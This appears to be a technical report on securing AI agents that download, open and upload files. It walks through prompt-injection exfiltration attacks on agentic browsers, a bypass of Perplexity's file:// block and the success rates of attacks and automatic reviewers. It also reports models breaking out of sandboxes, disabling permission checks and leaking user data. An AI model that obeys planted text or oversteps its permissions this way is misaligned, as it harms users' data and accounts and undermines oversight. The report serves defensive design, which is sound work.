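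If the agent does that errand in the cloud, the PDF lands on a remote disk that doesn't hold the user's payslips, passport scans or other programs. If the "invoice" turns out to be an installer and the agent opens it, the program runs on a machine with little on it. This is safer than having the agent work in the user's Downloads folder, and it doesn't depend on the model noticing anything wrong. But it protects only what is on the user's disk, not everything else the errand involves.

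**Signed-in accounts.** The agent must log in to the supplier's portal and the accounting site to fetch the invoice and file it. OpenAI has the user type passwords into a secure form that sends them straight to the remote browser, bypassing the model. A second model checks the login page for signs of phishing. But the login stays on the remote machine and carries over to later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. Although the computer is separate, the agent acts on the user's real accounts, so a payment approved or a record deleted there stays approved or deleted. A hostile program on the same machine might also be able to take over the open sessions, depending on how well the machine isolates the browser from other programs.

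Jones and colleagues would reset the environment, including files, memory and identity, at the end of each task, and would ask the user again before carrying any of it over. OpenAI keeps the logins for convenience. Under the stricter rule, a user who reconciles invoices every Monday would have to sign in to two sites each week. That seems a small burden for an accounting system, but it would defeat the point of leaving an agent to run unattended.

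Once an agent has read an invoice or an email, the contents are in the model's context, and planted text can make the agent send them out, as in the Trail of Bits attacks. This doesn't require running a program or breaking out of the machine. OpenAI gives the example of a comment on a restaurant site that contains instructions for the agent to find a password reset code in the user's Gmail and send it to a malicious website. Jones and colleagues saw a related failure without any planted text. When told to fill in a form "ASAP", an agent took the user's name and phone number from a local text file and sometimes submitted them, after stating that it would ask first.

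ChatGPT agent produced slide decks and spreadsheets for the user to download. Downloading one moves it from the agent's isolated machine to the user's disk, and the user is likely to trust it as their own agent's work. If the agent passes on a file it downloaded from a supplier, the user gets the supplier's file unchanged, but any download mark on it will lack the supplier's address, just as it does when a colleague downloads the supplier's invoice from the accounting site. A spreadsheet that the agent built itself is less likely to contain working malware, but it can still contain sentences and figures copied from a hostile page.

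Even after the virtual computer was discarded, OpenAI kept ChatGPT agent's browsing history and screenshots with the conversation until the user deleted them, and then for up to 90 days. OpenAI's compliance logs for companies included the conversation but not the agent's individual actions on the virtual computer, so a security team tracing a bad file could read the employee's request but not see the download.

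The separation can also fail. An outside testing partner saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model rates the incident as low severity. The company's monitoring also found the model working around broken permission hooks and, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, starting helper agents with permission checks disabled. Anthropic interprets this behavior as the model trying to finish the user's task, with no goal of its own.

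*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested its models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of them impossible to solve from inside. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1%. However, Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The results are also weak evidence of how the models would behave in a well-built sandbox, which would have fewer ways out.

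### How often injected instructions work in 2026

Many of these safeguards would be unnecessary if agents never obeyed planted text. Developers now publish figures on how close their agents come to this, but the figures differ greatly, mostly because developers use different tests.

VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 separates the results by number of attempts. The Decoder, an AI news site, gives results for Opus 5, released later that year, from Anthropic's browser tests and a general test by the security firm Gray Swan. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers OpenAI's August figures for attacks hidden in material an agent handles, such as emails, web pages and uploaded files.

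The newest comparison, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, comes from outside the laboratories. It adds attacks modelled on real ones the firm has found to office tasks from GDPval, an existing benchmark of professional work. The attackers' goals include stealing data, installing ransomware and manipulating systems without authorisation.

| Test | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Computer use through the screen (VentureBeat) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% on one attempt; 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards |
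| 129 browser scenarios (The Decoder) | Claude Opus 5 | 0% |
| Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts (The Decoder) | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| OpenAI's tests of hidden instructions (TechRepublic) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% |
| Office tasks with planted attacks (PromptArmor) | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% |
| Same | GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% |
| Same | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% each |
| Same | GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% |

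Opus 5 appears at both 0% and 10%, and GPT-5.6 Sol at both 3.77% and 33.3%. The figures in each pair are compatible because the developers' tests and PromptArmor's use different attacks, tasks and surrounding software, and Anthropic's zero is for browser agents in its own products. Still, the developers' figures alone give a much more favorable picture. PromptArmor has an interest in less favorable results, since it sells protection against these attacks and advertises that its benchmark succeeds where others fail.

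If an attack has a true success rate of *p* and the scenarios are independent, the chance of seeing no success in 129 of them is (1 − *p*)^129, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 2.3%. So even if the 129 scenarios are a fair sample of what browser agents meet, which is a generous assumption, the result of zero successes is compatible with a true rate of up to about one attack in 43. PromptArmor's low figures are just as uncertain. Every percentage on its leaderboard fits a total of 210 runs per model, and PromptArmor reports five runs per case, which would make 42 cases. Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% would then be five successes, possibly all from one case.

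The Opus 4.6 row shows that repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed. The measured rate was only 78.6%, so some situations must have been much harder to break than others. This suggests that designers can remove whole groups of attacks by narrowing what an agent may do. The same model, with no added safeguards, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

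Models have quickly become better at resisting prompt injection. On Gray Swan's test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1, from September, as its most robust model so far on the external benchmark for hidden instructions. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

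All of these percentages apply only when an attack is present. The chance that an ordinary errand goes wrong also depends on how many invoices contain planted text, which none of these tests measured. An attacker can easily make many attempts, however. If someone sent the same doctored invoice to a thousand companies whose agents resisted as well as Gemini 4 Carbon did in PromptArmor's test, they could expect about 24 agents to obey it.

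## October 2025 to July 2026: from banning downloads to approving them

Even if some agents will obey planted text whatever their developers do, a developer can limit the harm by removing abilities from all agents. OpenAI did that with ChatGPT Atlas, a Mac browser with ChatGPT built in. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), its agent could click and type on websites, but it could not download files, run code in the browser, install extensions or reach the computer's file system. OpenAI shut Atlas down less than ten months after launch, and its replacement lets the agent download files.

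### What the documented rules allow

The Atlas ban covered only the agent. A person could still save files by hand, and OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT Atlas*, list an improved downloads menu in November 2025. On the invoice errand, the agent could find the March invoice on the supplier's portal, but the user had to click "Download", so a person again controlled what was saved from the browser to disk. The ban would also have blocked the last step of the attack on Operator. It did not prevent harms that need no file, and OpenAI warned at launch that its safeguards would not stop every attack.

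The ban on downloads lasted about as long as Atlas did. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* still listed it in June 2026. In July, OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* announced that Atlas would stop working on August 9, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that it is gone. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) attributed the closure to business strategy, with OpenAI cutting side projects to catch up with Anthropic. OpenAI's July notice presents downloads as one of several improvements, alongside multiple tabs and better navigation, and cites no safety finding to explain why OpenAI withheld the ability in June and promoted it in July.

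The replacement is the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app. ChatGPT can start downloads there and, in OpenAI's words, "may ask before saving a file". OpenAI does not specify when it will ask.

Companies get firmer rules. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes separate permissions for downloads and uploads, which administrators can set site by site. Where two rules overlap, "Block" takes precedence, and no member can override it. An administrator could therefore allow downloads only from the supplier's portal. An ordinary approval for a website lasts for one turn (the agent's work on one message) or one conversation. Unless the administrator prevents it, members can also save "Always allow" approvals, including one for downloads from all websites. Within the administrator's limits, a member who saves that one is no longer asked to approve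 downloads.

Anthropic's current rules for Claude in Chrome, an extension that works in the user's own browser, do not ban downloads outright. Under the *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, a user can choose "Always allow actions on this site" to let Claude click and type there without asking, but Claude still needs explicit approval to download a file, enter potentially sensitive information or grant an authorisation. Anthropic also prohibits Claude from downloading files from untrusted sources, whatever the user has permitted.

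It is less clear how these rules combine with the permission modes. In "Manually approve", Claude asks before it acts, and the guide lists downloads among the actions it checks. In "Automatically approve", Claude reviews each action for safety, blocks what it judges unsafe and sometimes asks the user. This mode is the default in the newer side panel, which runs as a session of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general computer work. In "Skip all approvals", Claude doesn't pause, and nothing checks its actions automatically.

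The guide then lists the actions that need explicit permission in every mode: changing permission settings, granting authorisations and entering potentially sensitive information. This list omits downloading a file, which is on the list for always-allowed sites. The plainest reading is that the promise to ask about downloads applies only to manual approval. In automatic mode the safety check would then decide whether to ask about the invoice, and in skip mode the download would go ahead without a prompt. The omission could also be a mistake, since Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists downloading a file as a high-risk action that requires confirmation, without limiting this to a particular mode. A user who wants to be sure of a prompt should choose manual approval.

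The ban on untrusted sources has a different weakness. Anthropic's guide doesn't define "untrusted", and if nothing checks Claude's actions in skip mode, the ban there seems to rest on Claude's own judgment. A website is also a poor guide to who wrote a file. Suppose a user has marked a webmail site as always allowed, and a stranger emails them an attachment called "March invoice". A rule based on the site would let the file through even though it isn't trustworthy.

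Google's help page for Chrome's agent feature, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, gives "fetching receipts" as an example task. It lists actions that Gemini aims to confirm first, such as sending messages, submitting forms and opening sites with sensitive financial data, and steps that Gemini may hand back to the user, such as the final payment. Downloads are on neither list. Google offers both lists as examples, so Chrome may still ask about some downloads, but users can't learn this from the help page. The policies named in Google's *Gemini in Chrome* give administrators no finer control, only one overall setting and lists of allowed and blocked addresses.

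Chrome does check downloads indirectly. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that approves or rejects each action the agent proposes. It works only from metadata about the action, so text on a web page can't reach it directly. It mainly checks whether the action serves the user's goal. It should therefore stop an agent that a hostile page has sent to fetch a "support tool", but it would probably approve the download of a doctored invoice, because downloading the invoice is the goal.

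Chromium's source code suggests that Google's engineers have thought about saving files. It defines a switch whose name refers to deferring the download file picker until the user takes over, and another for blocking the file picker of the File System Access API, the browser feature that the attack on Operator exploited. The names alone don't establish that Chrome ships with either switch on. For companies, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes an agent that logs into several billing sites and retrieves and reconciles PDF invoices, under the same data-loss rules as employees. Those rules cover data leaving the company, not hostile files coming in.

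### A file's stages after it arrives

Most of these rules apply only to the click that starts the download. None of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google guides describes a full process for checking the file afterwards and deciding what the agent may do with it. The operating systems have parts of such a process. Protected View allows reading but not editing, and macOS changes a file's flags when a user approves it.

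The six approval states below are this report's synthesis, not any vendor's design. They assume the harness first saves each download in a holding folder that the agent and other programs can't access. An unrestricted terminal would let the agent bypass this restriction, so the folder needs the kind of isolation that separate computers or accounts provide.

| State | Model reads it | Program opens it | It runs | It is moved or shared | Who may advance a file to this state, and on what evidence |
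|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived | No | No | No | No | The harness, when the download finishes; it records the source and the hash |
| Inspected | Only the findings: type, size, scan result | Scanner only | No | No | The harness, after a malware scan and a check that the bytes match the claimed file type |
| Readable as data | Yes, as untrusted text | Isolated text extractor only | No | No | The harness, by a fixed rule, if the scan found nothing and the user's task needs the contents |
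| Openable | Yes, if already readable | Yes, with macros and editing off | No | No | The user, or an administrator's rule for that source and file type |
| Runnable | Yes, if already readable | Yes | Yes, in a sandbox | No | The user or an administrator, on a valid signature from the publisher they expected |
| Released | Yes, if already readable | Yes | Only if already runnable | Yes, to the folder that the approval names; an upload needs its own decision | The user, or a rule the user set for this task, on the source, the hash and the destination |

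The last column doesn't include the model. The model can send the harness a request to advance a file, but its assessment of the file shouldn't count as evidence, because the file or the page that offered it may have influenced that assessment. A file's name can also contain planted text, so the harness should refer to a new file by a neutral label until the file is readable.

Different files go through different states in the table. The March invoice arrives, passes inspection, becomes readable so the agent can find the amount and due date, becomes openable so a person can look at it, and goes to the company's invoices folder. It never needs to be runnable. If the agent only has to file the invoice, the file can skip the readable state, which keeps any text planted in the PDF from reaching the model. The agent has no reason to read an installer's contents, but someone has to decide whether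 the installer may run.

The table puts reading before opening because extracting text in isolation can't run a program on the user's machine. That order suits an agent with few permissions. For an agent that can send email and make payments, reading may be the riskier step because the file could contain planted instructions. A harness could limit what the agent may do after it reads an untrusted file, much as Trail of Bits proposed for websites, with a similar loss of useful work.

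The user wouldn't see most of the six-state process for handling a PDF. The harness handles the first three transitions by itself, an administrator's rule can make PDFs from the supplier's portal openable, and the user answers one question about where the invoice should go. The extra work falls on the developer, who has to build the holding folder and keep the record of states.

### Why the approval has to name the bytes

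An approval is only useful if the file that the agent later uses is the one that somebody approved. Suppose this happens to the invoice:

1. At 10:00 the agent downloads march.pdf into the ordinary Downloads folder. The harness scans it, and the user looks at a preview and approves moving it to the company's invoices folder.
2. At 10:02 something replaces march.pdf with another file that has the same name, layout and amount but a different bank account number. Malware could do this. So could a second agent that has obeyed planted text, if it has write access to Downloads, as agents can in Microsoft's Windows preview.
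3. At 10:05 the first agent moves march.pdf to the invoices folder, and the next payment run uses the new account number.

If the approval refers to the file's name and location, the forged invoice goes through, because neither has changed. An approval for the website also lets it through, because the log still lists the portal as the source of march.pdf. If the approval includes the file's hash, the harness recomputes the hash at 10:05, finds that it differs, and refuses the file. It then treats the replacement as a new file in the "arrived" state, with no known source.

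The check has to cover the bytes that the harness uses. If the harness hashes a file in Downloads and then moves it by name, an attacker can swap the file between the two steps. The holding folder prevents this because the harness scans, previews, hashes and moves the same protected copy.

Fenoglio, Gjoreski and colleagues (2026), in *WebAgents*, built this kind of binding for a related problem. Their users download a package, a signed archive containing a workflow for an agent, such as a literature review. A runtime on the user's side takes a snapshot of the package without executing it, computes its hashes and verifies the publisher's signature. It then checks whether the user trusts that publisher's key, and the user grants or denies permissions and chooses a model. The runtime writes these decisions into a Run Plan, which a hash ties to the exact snapshot. Immediately before execution,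 it checks the snapshot, the permissions and the plan again. If the package has changed since the inspection, or the user's decisions no longer match the plan, the runtime refuses to run the package rather than silently updating the plan.

Fenoglio and colleagues found that the system blocked all 716 deliberate violations of its rules and accepted all 295 matched harmless runs. Their more useful result came from switching off one protection at a time. Without the final recheck, the system caught only 17 of the 55 violations (30.9%) in which something changed after the plan. It also missed 16 of the 34 authorisation violations, where consent had expired or didn't belong to that run. Careful inspection at the start therefore did not protect the user from later changes, and approvals also need an expiry date.

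The researchers designed the violations themselves and ran them with simulated models and services, so the perfect score shows that the rules work as intended, but not that they would still work on a compromised machine. Their packages also contain no scripts or programs, which makes them easier to control than an ordinary installer. The researchers acknowledge that a valid signature identifies the key that signed a package but doesn't show that the package is safe.

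The checks were fast, with a median preparation time of under half a second for each of three packages. Validating the workflow's structure took much of that time. A PDF has no workflow to validate, so a harness could hash it without a noticeable delay.

Binding an approval to a file's hash can mean asking the user about the same document repeatedly. If the user fills in a field and the PDF program saves the file, the hash changes and the old approval no longer applies. Some portals generate a new PDF for each request, with a new creation time inside, so downloading the same invoice twice can produce two hashes. A harness can ask less often by using a broader rule, such as accepting any PDF from this portal for this task, but that rule would also accept a forged PDF on the portal. A hash wouldn't catch that forgery either, because it can only detect changes made after the approval.

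A prompt before the download can't approve a file's specific contents, because the harness has no bytes to hash yet. When Claude in Chrome asks whether it may download a file, the user is approving a request to an address, and the server can return any file. The prompt is still useful because refusing it keeps the file off the disk. But approval of specific contents has to come after the file arrives, and none of the product guides describes such an approval.

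### The vendors' case for fewer prompts

More decisions could mean more prompts, but vendors have been moving toward fewer. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have introduced automatic reviewers for their coding agents and extended them to browser work. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give OpenAI's reasons in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Frequent prompts frustrate people, who then switch to a mode with no enforced limits or write rules that permit almost anything. One user's settings permanently allowed a command that starts another agent with its safeguards off. Other users approve commands they don't understand. Agents that have to stop every few minutes are also of little use for long tasks.

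In OpenAI's system, a coding agent works inside a sandbox, and a second agent reviews any action that would cross its boundary. OpenAI illustrates this with 10,000 actions from its own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue in 4 cases and asked the user in 3. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

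Anthropic's figures show similar habits among users of Claude Code, its coding agent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that almost half of active command-line users have written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Users approve 97% of the prompts they do get, up from the 93% reported in Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

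Such approval rates are weak evidence of fatigue by themselves, though commentators often cite them as proof. If 97% of requests are harmless, an attentive user will approve 97%. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which can't get tired, approves 99.1% of the requests it receives. Measuring attention requires including a request that a careful person would refuse and counting how many people refuse it.

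Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

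The study also suggests that a second look by a tired person would have stopped about one in twenty of the automatic reviewer's mistakes. The reviewer let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the human testers caught 6 of those.

There are good reasons not to apply these numbers directly to downloads. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command couldn't harm anything of theirs, and people may check more carefully when their own accounts are at risk. Reading a shell command also takes skill, whereas most office workers can tell whether they expected an invoice from a particular supplier. A browser agent on the invoice errand might ask only one or two questions, not fifty. The drop from 17% to 5% probably carries over best, because it compares the same kind of people doing the same task, differing mainly in how many prompts they had already seen.

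Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. This is weaker evidence than the controlled study because people chose their own modes and may have used them for different work.

### How often automatic reviewers fail

An automatic reviewer can block harmless actions or let dangerous ones through. When Anthropic described its reviewer's design, it reported that the reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. The reviewer let through 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 real cases, the true rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

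OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of an overeager agent and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data. Trębacz and colleagues say that it does not guarantee security and that testers found ways to mislead it. It also never reviews what happens inside the sandbox. Anthropic's reviewer has a comparable gap, because it skips most file edits within the project folder.

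Results from outside tests vary as much as those from the prompt injection tests did. Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's reviewer with synthetic failures, and the share the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much higher miss rate of 81% in a test on 128 deliberately ambiguous cases.

Anthropic also commissioned a comparison from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each through a common set of browser tools. No attack succeeded against the three newest Claude models with automatic review, but only 0.09% succeeded on average when those models ran without added safeguards, so the models themselves account for most of that result. The effect of automatic review is clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and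 5.83% with review, a reduction of about two-thirds. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model and did not test the protections in either company's own browser extension.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its reviewer had recognised the danger but accepted consent that covered something else. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The equivalent mistake with a download would be to treat "get me the March invoice" as permission to open or run whatever arrived. Separate approval states make this mistake harder, because the harness can look up whether anybody has approved the file for running, instead of leaving a model to infer it from the conversation.

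Anthropic's reviewer also receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and removes the command results so that planted text can't reach the reviewer. The reviewer therefore can't tell where the agent got a detail that the user never mentioned. If the agent proposes to open march.pdf, the reviewer may not know whether the file came from the supplier's portal or a stranger's email. The harness would have to supply that from its own download record.

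### Dividing the decisions

The evidence favours asking people few questions, and only about decisions where they have information the software lacks. In the same Anthropic data, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, against 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections were probably about quality rather than danger, but the difference suggests that people read a plan more carefully than one in a long series of permission prompts.

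For the invoice errand, the user could approve a plan at the start to fetch one PDF from this portal and put it in this folder. The harness would then inspect the file, enforce the plan's limits and check the hash, none of which requires anyone's attention. An automatic reviewer could handle cases the plan doesn't cover, such as a portal that has moved its invoices to a new address. A person or an administrator should still decide whether to make a file runnable. The need for this is rare on this kind of errand, and a reviewer that misses 10% of dangerous actions is a poor last check before a program runs.

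The prompt to the user also has to contain information the user can judge. "Allow download?" gives a person no basis for deciding except the wish to get the task done. "The portal sent a program, not a PDF. You asked for an invoice. Delete it?" states the mismatch and makes deletion the easy answer. The harness can write this prompt from its inspection record without consulting the model.

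## 2025 to 2026: files leaving the machine, and why uploading is a separate decision

Approval states determine what may happen to a file on the user's machine, but sending the file to someone else is a separate decision. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups showed how easily agents can send files off the machine. In two of the best-documented cases, the agent had never downloaded the file that left, so even the strictest check on downloads would have made no difference.

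### Local files taken through the browser

Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Web*, tested four agents: OpenAI's Operator, Browser Use, Do Browser and OpenOperator. They built a travel website, planted instructions in its visitor comments, and gave the agents ordinary jobs on the site, such as summarising a page. The planted instructions led the agents into nine kinds of harm, including joining a video call with the camera on and posting under the user's name. The attacks succeeded 80% to 100% of the time.

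Browser Use, which starts a fresh browser on the user's own computer, is the most important case for files. When asked for a summary, it opened the computer's hosts file, a short text file that matches network names to addresses, and submitted the contents to the researchers' server. Few people would mind that file leaking, but an agent that can read it can probably also read private files on the same disk, such as payslips.

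Which files an agent can reach depends largely on where its browser runs. Operator and OpenOperator worked on remote machines that held none of the user's files. Do Browser, an extension in the user's own Chrome, could reach local files only if the user had granted it access. The models in these tests are now old and the success rates are out of date, but this difference in file access still applies.

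Perplexity's Comet also runs on the user's machine and uses the user's logins. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, published in March 2026, describes a test in which the security firm's researchers sent a calendar invitation from one account and asked Comet, in another account, to accept the meeting. Text planted in the invitation led Comet to an outside page and from there into the folders on the disk. Comet opened a file of dummy credentials, then loaded a web address containing the file's contents, which the researchers could read in the request to their server. In one version, Comet warned the user after the data had been sent. In another, it worked in the background and gave no warning. The user still got the expected response, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you*.

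Ordinary browsers can also display local files, through addresses that begin with file://, and Comet was designed to open them on request. The attack worked because Comet also opened them when a stranger's text made doing so look like part of accepting a meeting.

Zenity Labs reported the flaw on October 22, 2025. On January 23, 2026, Perplexity changed the browser's code to bar the agent from file:// addresses, whatever the model decides. Users can still open them. Four days later, Zenity found that putting another prefix in front of the same address got past the block. Perplexity patched that on February 11, and Zenity confirmed the repair two days later. Putting the rule in code was the right choice, but rules that match addresses often have gaps like this because one file can have several addresses. A block on the browser's function for reading local files wouldn't depend on how the address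 is written.

Zenity says its researchers kept rewording the invitation and testing it on their own accounts until it worked reliably for many ordinary requests. An attacker who did the same might need only one attempt on the real victim, so a test based on a single untuned attempt probably understates the risk.

In August 2026, Zenity's researchers presented attacks on five AI browsers at the Black Hat security conference, and SC Media reported the results. They took over a whole PC through Comet in about five seconds, because its agent could write local files as well as read them. Perplexity has since fixed that flaw. They got the Claude extension to send phishing emails and add files to the user's Google Drive, and ChatGPT Atlas to make a user's private code repositories public. Chrome with Gemini did best on local files, which the researchers couldn't get it to touch, but they did get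 it to delete servers in a cloud account. Google was the only one of the five companies to patch everything Zenity reported. The other companies couldn't reproduce some flaws, had seen them before or didn't think them worth fixing.

These demonstrations came from a company that sells security for AI agents, and the report gives no success rates, so they show what can happen but not how often. The Atlas case is still useful for anyone designing an upload check, because the agent changed who could read files that were already online without moving any file.

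### Leaks without an upload field or without an attacker

An agent can also carry data out in its own context and type it into a page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven agentic browsers for this in early 2026, using pages they had built. In four of them (Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet), the agent read content that another site had embedded in the page. With Atlas, they stole data in both directions, from the embedded frame to the outer page and from the outer page to the frame. The other three of these four met the conditions for the attack, but the researchers' simple planted instruction didn't work on them, and they didn't try to write a better one. Claude for Chrome and Atlas in agent mode also read passwords that the page showed only as dots.

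Agents with less access were generally safer. Firefox's AI mode was the least risky and could also do the least, according to the University of Washington, where both researchers work.

They also found that some agents mix information from different sites. Near the end of the tests, they asked Comet which animals an invented person liked, and it listed animals from several pages visited earlier. In the same way, details from an invoice that an agent reads on Monday could appear in a form it fills in on Friday, after the file itself is gone.

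Wang and colleagues measured how often such leaks happen under attack. In their benchmark, the user first has the agent do something on a page with private data, such as a bank or pharmacy account, then gives it a harmless task on a page where an attacker has planted instructions. They paired ten kinds of private page with five kinds of destination and ran Atlas and Comet three times on each pair. Their counts add up to 99 leaks in 150 runs for Atlas, 92 for Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100 for Comet with Gemini 3.1 Pro. That is roughly two runs in three, even though they counted a leak only if the agent wrote out exactly the data the attacker wanted. The set-up favours the attacker, who knows what kind of data the user has just viewed. Without planted text, the agents leaked nothing when they visited the two pages one after the other. But when one page embedded the other and the user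 asked for a summary of everything, the open-source browser BrowserOS leaked every time with no attacker involved.

For *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 desktop tasks in which the user's instruction is harmless and the danger lies in the surroundings or the result. Twenty-five of the tasks concern data leaks. In their example, the agent forwards a document containing confidential credentials to someone outside the organisation. They ran each task three times and counted the task as a failure if any run ended in harm, which gives higher failure rates than a single run would.

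| Agent | Data-leak tasks that ended in harm |
|---|---|
| Six open models | 96% to 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 92% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, taking steps from a coordinating model | 100% |

The 44% for Opus comes from only 25 tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 63%. Both Claude models are also now several releases old.

How the failures happened may matter more than how often. When a Claude model refused a task, it nearly always did so at the first step, and it rarely reconsidered once it had started. Uploads usually come at the end of a task, after the model has settled into carrying it out. Ding and colleagues also saw Opus read abusive messages and forward them anyway, apparently treating sending as neutral delivery. A model that does this would be a weak check on outgoing files.

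Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had refused when working alone and replaced the user's request with a list of small steps written by a coordinating model. Dividing the work among several agents in this way raised the rate of harmful outcomes from 27.9% to 79.1%. *From Monoliths to Swarms* offers a reason: an agent that sees only part of the task can't easily check whether the data it has belongs on a given site. An instruction such as "Attach this file to this form" doesn't include the information needed for that check.

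### Two questions about the same file

Approving a download means deciding whether the file could damage the machine or steer the agent, based on its source, type, scan result and perhaps a signature. An upload needs a separate decision about whether the file's contents may go to a particular recipient, under a particular account, for a particular task, because sharing them could harm whoever they belong to or describe.

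Whether a file is safe to open and whether it should be uploaded are separate questions. A payslip can pass every scan and still be something no outsider should see. It may also be right to send a security firm a malicious program for analysis, even though that program should never run on the user's machine.

Downloading and uploading also happen at different times. When the March invoice arrives at 10:00, the harness can record the portal, the bytes and the hash. It can't record where the agent will try to send the file at 10:20, and often the agent hasn't chosen a destination yet, because that depends on what happens in between. The harness could record permitted readers when the file arrives, and some research designs make this a formal rule. But the list still has to be checked against the actual recipient when the agent sends the file.

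Suppose the invoice has passed inspection and the user has approved it for release to the company's invoices folder. The agent might then try to upload it to at least three places.

The user asked the agent to upload the invoice to the accounting site, which needs it to do its job. The remaining risk is that the browser is signed in to the wrong account. If the user also keeps the books of a small side business on the same site, the browser may be signed in to that account instead. Both accounts have the same origin, so a check on the web address would pass, and the company's invoice would go to the side business.

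The accounting site is down, so the agent saves the file to the user's personal cloud drive for safekeeping. At first nobody new can read it. But the company can't delete that copy or control its sharing, and the user will still have it after changing jobs. Whether this is acceptable depends on the company's rules, so the user may not be entitled to approve it alone. If the company uses the same drive service, the two drives may share an origin, and again only the account distinguishes them.

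The accounting site rejects the invoice PDF, so the agent finds a free file-conversion website, uploads the invoice and downloads the result. The upload gives the supplier's bank details and prices to a company that nobody chose, even though it looks like a sensible step in the task. The converted file is also a new download from an unknown source, so the user's earlier approval doesn't cover it. A converter that runs on the user's machine avoids the upload, and the harness should refuse the website by default.

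The invoice has the same hash and download approval in each case, but uploading it is acceptable for the company's books, probably not for the drive, and not for the converter.

A harness could enforce part of this without judging content. It could require the agent to ask before reading or attaching a local file, unless the agent fetched or made that file during the current task or the user named it. That rule would have stopped Browser Use from taking the hosts file and Comet from opening the credentials, because neither file had anything to do with the task. It wouldn't stop the converter, and it would need a reliable record of the agent's downloads. It has to cover reading as well as attaching, since Comet sent out the credentials by loading a page.

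### When the user's request is already permission

A user who tells the agent to file an invoice in the accounting site has already permitted the upload if the request names both the file and the destination, as in "Download the March invoice from the supplier's portal and upload it to our company's books." The harness can turn that sentence into a permission for one upload, tied to the accounting site's origin, the company's account and the file that the agent fetched from that portal. If all three match when the agent tries to upload, the harness doesn't need to ask again. An unnecessary prompt would do some harm, given how rarely Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command after a long run of prompts.

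Many requests leave either the file or the destination unspecified. If a user says "Get this invoice to our accountant," the agent has to find the address, possibly in an email that someone else wrote. If the user says "Upload whatever they need for the audit," the agent has to choose the files based on the recipient's web page. In both cases, a stranger's text can determine which file is sent or where it goes, so the user should see the actual file and destination before anything leaves the machine.

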